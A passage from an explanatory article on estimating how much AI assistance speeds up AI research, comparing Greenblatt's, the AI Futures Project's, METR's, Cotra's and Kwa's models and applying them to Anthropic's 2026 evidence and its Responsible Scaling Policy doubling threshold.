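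- Companies may already have balanced their spending on labor and compute. A wheat farm with 100 times less water would fail, but 100 times more water would hardly help. Greenblatt doubts this matters much, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless for lack of labor.

His reply to the wheat example is based on total compute, so it is much weaker if progress depends on experiments near the scale of the largest models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

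SlowCorp is also hard to judge fairly. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time for an ordinary training run, so it would probably fail if it had to use today's methods. An industry that had always worked under those conditions would have developed other methods, and nobody knows how well those methods would work.

The symmetry premise matters more than any guess about SlowCorp. Under Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas function, making staff 50 times slower divides software progress by 8.6, and making them 50 times faster multiplies it by 8.6. Under a CES function with ρ = −1, the slowdown would divide progress by 28, but the speedup would multiply it by only 2.2. Someone can therefore agree that SlowCorp would make very little progress and still expect AutomatedCorp to gain little from its faster staff.

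Greenblatt's best defense of the premise is a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same amount of compute. They might worry that faster labor would barely help them, but they would be wrong, since human companies get a lot done. People might be making the same mistake. This is a fair argument against assuming a nearby limit on the gains from faster labor, but it can't rule one out.

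### The December 2025 model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which calculates the multiplier from the state of automation at each moment. It starts with coding, where AI gradually takes over more tasks. The remaining tasks limit total coding labor because one kind of coding is a poor substitute for another. The model then converts this parallel labor into serial labor by taking roughly its square root, so 100 times as many coders are worth about the same as making the existing ones 10 times faster.

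Serial coding labor and experiment compute go into a CES function with ρ at −0.155. The result is experiment throughput, or roughly how much experimental work the company gets done. Research taste determines how much the company learns from that work:

research effort = experiment throughput × research taste

The model assigns a research taste of 1 to the median researcher and 3.7 to one at the top 0.1 percent. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so average taste rises slowly until AI surpasses most of the staff.

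This structure gives much smaller speedups before coding is fully automated than the earlier timelines model did. The earlier model put the multiplier halfway to its final value, on a logarithmic scale, when AI was halfway to a superhuman coder, so a final value of 5x meant roughly 2.2x at the halfway point. A programming error also made its early speedups too high.

In the new calculation, if a company's AI does half of all coding tasks for free and its human coders move to the other half, total coding labor rises by a factor of 2.8, equivalent to a serial speedup of 1.7x. This uses the model's default setting for how poorly coding tasks substitute for each other. The effect on research depends on the ceiling for coding labor alone, which the model's designers put between 2x and 201x with 90 percent confidence. With a ceiling of 20x, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale,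 experiment throughput rises by a factor of only 1.2. Even a 100x serial speedup in coding would raise it by a factor of only 3.9, compared with the 5x that Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated in April.

### Why a lasting 2x multiplier fades

The earlier timelines model also assumed that if AI made research twice as productive forever, software would improve twice as fast forever. But good ideas get harder to find as software improves. The new model accounts for this with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

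growth rate of software = research effort ÷ (level of software)^β

A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, so a company must keep increasing its research effort to keep software improving at a steady rate. If AI permanently doubles that effort, software at first improves twice as fast, but the company also reaches the harder problems sooner.

Suppose effort was already growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, the increase that Kwa attributes to growing compute, and software was improving at a steady rate. If a lasting 2x multiplier were then applied to effort, software would be improving only 1.33 times as fast as normal after a year and a half, and 1.14 times as fast after three years. Eventually, the company would be about a year and a half ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and improving at the old rate.

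Faster growth lasts only if the multiplier keeps rising, for example because better AI has better research taste and so helps build still better AI. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, improvement in taste alone wasn't quite enough to sustain this loop. Each doubling of the multiplier took 20 percent longer than the last, although the doublings sped up in 38 percent of simulations.

Very large multipliers can therefore accompany much smaller gains in the pace of progress. In one run of the model where the loop narrowly failed to sustain itself, the multiplier rose from 24x to 270x in the year after full automation, but AI made only a little over two years' worth of ordinary progress. The multiplier is the company's pace relative to that of unaided humans working on the same problems, who by then would have been progressing very slowly.

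Davidson's *Speed-up calculator*, a Forethought tool, directly estimates the lasting change in pace when the loop doesn't sustain itself. After full automation, growth in compute provides more and better AI researchers each year, so research labor grows faster than it does through hiring. Better software also improves the researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − r), where r is the strength of this feedback. At an r of 0.5, the growth rate doubles. Davidson's quick best guess is that software would progress 3.3 times as fast as today. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. This is compatible with a 25x multiplier because Davidson compares the new pace with today's.

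### Revisions in 2026

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduced the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8 and left out full coding automation and superhuman research taste. Most of its simulations still produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, so a large increase doesn't depend on those two assumptions. The increase arrives later than in the AI Futures Model's faster scenarios.

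In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the delay while a company trains an AI system with new algorithms before benefiting from them. This made the modeled progress after coding automation somewhat slower. The model's median estimate is now that coders would work 32 times as fast when AI can replace them all, though Kokotajlo uses 20x because people may not use AI efficiently. With the 20x ceiling from the earlier illustration, coding speedups of 20x to 32x would multiply experiment throughput by only 2.6 to 3.

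Lifland also became more optimistic about research taste, based on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. He raised the advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7x to 4x, and the parameter for how fast AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. If the other December settings still hold, these changes make each doubling of the multiplier take about 7 percent longer than the last, instead of 20 percent. Kokotajlo sets the improvement parameter at 3. The AI Futures Project says this parameter is the biggest source of disagreement among its forecasters about how fast progress would be after AI automates coding.

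## What the conversion says about AI companies in 2026

The most detailed public evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic. The newest evidence is about overall progress, so estimating the labor speedup requires running the conversion backwards. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

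### Working backwards from a doubled pace

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the investigators. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on hundreds of benchmarks into one number per model. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

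The result depends on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the speedup to 1.4. METR also tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

On that guess, AI help alone makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast. With Greenblatt's software share of 2/3 and labor exponent of 0.55, that requires software progress 2.2 times as fast, and so a labor acceleration of about 4.2x. The conversion widens the uncertainty. If AI is still responsible for 80 percent of the gain, overall speedups of 1.3x and 3x correspond to labor accelerations of about 1.75x and 9x.

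Cotra's estimate of the required labor speedup is higher. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the labor speedup has to be the square of the software speedup, so making software progress two to three times faster requires a 4x to 9x labor speedup. The requirement rises as good ideas get harder to find, and Cotra thinks it may be about 10x after several months of faster progress.

The AI Futures Project's growth equation gives much the same answer. Suppose again that research effort would have grown by a factor of 1.6 a year without AI, which is just enough to keep software progress steady. With Greenblatt's numbers, a labor acceleration of 5.3x doubles the overall pace of progress at first. Keeping that pace doubled requires a labor acceleration of 10x after six months and 19x after a year.

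Cotra notes that 10x fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speedup at about 12x. These reports are weak support, because people tend to overestimate their own speedup.

The required speedup is much lower if Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to expand experiment compute in proportion. In that case, 2.5x labor and 2.5x compute would together be enough to double overall progress at first. The labor speedup would account for 44 percent of the acceleration, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

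METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't establish how much compute went to experiments. Under Tadepalli's explanation, both labor and experiment compute would have to reach about 3.6 times their usual trend to keep the pace doubled for six months.

### Anthropic's survey and the doubling threshold

Whether the pace of AI progress has doubled matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, since the aim is to detect the start of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

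In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview put the model below this threshold. The capabilities index had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend. But Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains and concluded that they had made the key advances without much help from AI.

The card's productivity gain "on the order of 4×" is the geometric mean of answers from technical staff who compared working with Mythos Preview to working with no AI. The company combined this with its own estimate of how much progress depends on researchers' output and got an overall progress multiplier below 2. It said a multiplier of 2 "would require uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe."

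Greenblatt's formula also implies that a 4x labor speedup is not enough to double the pace of AI progress, but the sources disagree on how large a speedup is needed. Greenblatt's figure is 5.3x, and in the April Redwood Research post he understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. Anthropic's statement implies about 40x.

With a software share of 2/3, a 40x requirement implies a labor exponent of about 0.25, below the 0.3 that Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible. But Anthropic may have used different assumptions. If the software share is 2/5, the exponent is 0.34, close to salaries' one-third share of research spending. A CES function with Greenblatt's weights and a ρ of about −0.8 would also produce 40x, because compute would then limit software progress to 2.7 times its normal pace. The card does not give enough detail to show which assumptions Anthropic used.

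A simpler explanation is that the survey did not measure labor acceleration. Anthropic describes the result as uplift "on individual tasks", and uplift on individual tasks overstates the overall gain when people choose their tasks with AI in mind. Greenblatt guessed that the labor speedup was 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail had estimates closer to 1.5x than to 4x. By his formula, a 1.55x labor speedup makes overall progress 1.18 times as fast.

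On this reading, Anthropic's tenfold gap is less strange. If a survey answer of 4 corresponds to a true factor of 1.55, an answer of 40 might correspond to about 3x if their logarithms stay in proportion, or about 8x if the gains above 1x do. Greenblatt's 5.3x is between the two. He didn't object to the statement if this was what Anthropic meant, but he wanted the company to say so.

Greenblatt did object to another of the card's arguments. Anthropic reasoned that even if AI had caused the recent acceleration, older models would have been responsible, not Mythos Preview. He thought this was backwards, because if weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. His objection does not affect the company's main argument, that people had made the advances themselves.

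The card's remaining evidence is mostly about whether the model can replace people. In a separate survey of 18 staff, only one thought it could stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Several early reports that it had made major research contributions by itself were exaggerated. But a tool can make researchers much faster without replacing any of them, a possibility Anthropic acknowledged and judged unlikely to produce a doubling.

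In July, Anthropic still placed its new Claude Opus 5 below the threshold. In August, its public Risk Report said research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version put the central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

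METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already met it.

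This is well above the 1.15x to 1.3x speedup that Greenblatt had forecast for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Either labor acceleration rose very quickly after April or his April guess was too low. Anthropic's code output gives some evidence about which is true.

### From merged code to labor acceleration

The eightfold rise in code merged per Anthropic contributor compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2024. Kwa converts it into a speedup in three steps:

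1. Research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa combines the two in a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the exponent on code is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI.
2. That share was about half, by Kwa's estimate. If AI helps only with code, output therefore rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. This is the labor acceleration.
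3. Under Greenblatt's formula, 2.8x labor makes software progress about 1.8 times faster. With a software share of 2/3, overall progress is about 1.5 times faster.

The answer depends little on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers with fast coding tools would move their time to other tasks, so they would still merge eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding extremely productive. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times faster and take up only 17 percent of their time. They would then have much more time for everything else, and labor acceleration would be 2.75x.

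Now suppose code is a very good substitute, with an elasticity of 3. Researchers would spend 95 percent of their time coding, so a coding speedup of only 4.2x would explain the extra code. Labor acceleration would be 3.07x, still close to 2.8x.

The close agreement is partly luck. For small changes in the elasticity σ around 1, with a coding share of β and M times as much code, Kwa finds:

change in ln(labor acceleration) ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

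The term in square brackets is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is very close to Anthropic's figure of 8. With 20 times as much code, Kwa's equations would give results from 3.4x to 6x for elasticities between 0.5 and 2, so the method will become less precise if code output keeps rising.

The coding share matters more. If it is 40 percent, producing eight times as much code implies a labor acceleration of 2.3x, and if it is 60 percent, 3.5x. The estimate also treats all code as equally valuable. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa gets an acceleration of 2.3x to 2.7x.

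Several other problems could lower the result:

- **Verbose code.** In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote more lines when they could use AI, by a factor somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57. Using 1.83 as a rough central value, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the version with unequal code gives a labor acceleration of only about 1.8x to 2.1x.
- **Barely useful code.** Much of the extra code may add little to research.
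- **Poor use of time.** The calculation assumes that people divide their time in whatever way helps research most, but they may write more code simply because doing so with AI is fun.

Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush gave these problems more weight. He argued that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value. Under Kwa's rule, a 2.5-fold increase implies a labor acceleration of 1.6x, about what Greenblatt guessed in April.

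Verbosity probably can't explain most of the increase, however. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, and Kwa doubts that the newer models are much wordier than their predecessors. The estimate could also be higher because AI helps with more than code. If it made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, labor acceleration would be 3.2x instead of 2.8x. Kwa settled on a central estimate of 2.5x from coding tools alone.

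Kwa expected Anthropic to reach its doubling threshold when research labor was sped up by around 3.5x, which would double the pace of software progress. But the threshold is for overall progress, which would be only 1.67 times as fast with that speedup.

The table compares the year's estimates for Anthropic. Where a source gives only one of the two speedups, the other comes from Greenblatt's formula.

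| Estimate | Labor acceleration | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, April | 1.55x | 1.2x |
| Staff survey, April, taken as labor acceleration | 4x | 1.75x |
| Kwa, from code merged in the second quarter | 2.5x | 1.4x |
| METR, October, counting only AI's contribution | 4.2x | 1.8x |
| Cotra, November, allowing for harder ideas | 10x | 2x |

The estimates describe different months, and AI tools improved quickly in between. A rise from about 2.5x in spring to 4x in October is believable, while a rise to 10x would be surprisingly fast. If Anthropic did expand its experiment compute, the later figures would be lower and closer to the spring estimate.

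Several of these calculations use square roots, for unrelated reasons. Kwa takes one because coding was half of research time. Greenblatt's old rule uses one because experiment compute is scarce, and Cotra's squaring is the same rule in reverse. The AI Futures Model uses one to convert a larger number of coders into faster coders. Kwa's square root turns eight times as much code into a 2.8x labor speedup, and a second root for scarce compute gives 1.7x software progress. Treating the 2.8x as software progress would leave out the compute bottleneck. Taking a further root for parallel work would also be a mistake, because Kwa's 2.8x is already a serial factor.

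### Measuring labor acceleration better

The most direct test would compare people's work with and without AI, but researchers are finding it hard to run. METR (2026) reported in a February update that more software developers were declining to join its trial because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speedup too low. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought AI was speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered the data very weak evidence of how much more.

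Tests of the models themselves have a different problem, which is that many are now too easy. Mythos Preview beat the human thresholds on almost all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the company could no longer use them to rule out dangerous capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Most of the benchmarks in the capabilities index were already too easy to give a precise score for Mythos Preview.

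Surveys are much cheaper, but METR warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey from an earlier Anthropic risk report and found it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Greenblatt thinks companies could still learn a lot from better surveys. He wants them to publish the exact questions, how long people spent on them, and what particular leaders believe the labor acceleration is. Ideally, an outside organization would run the surveys the same way at every company. He would rather hear from employees who understand the different measures and follow AI forecasting than from a representative sample. That would avoid much of the confusion over what "4x" means, though such employees may share forecasters' assumptions.

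Kwa suggests making more use of records companies already hold. Anthropic could check how much of its new code is padding or has little value, and how its researchers now divide their time. If they still spend about half their time coding, code and other work substitute for each other about as well as the Cobb-Douglas function assumes. A much lower share would mean other work has become the bottleneck.
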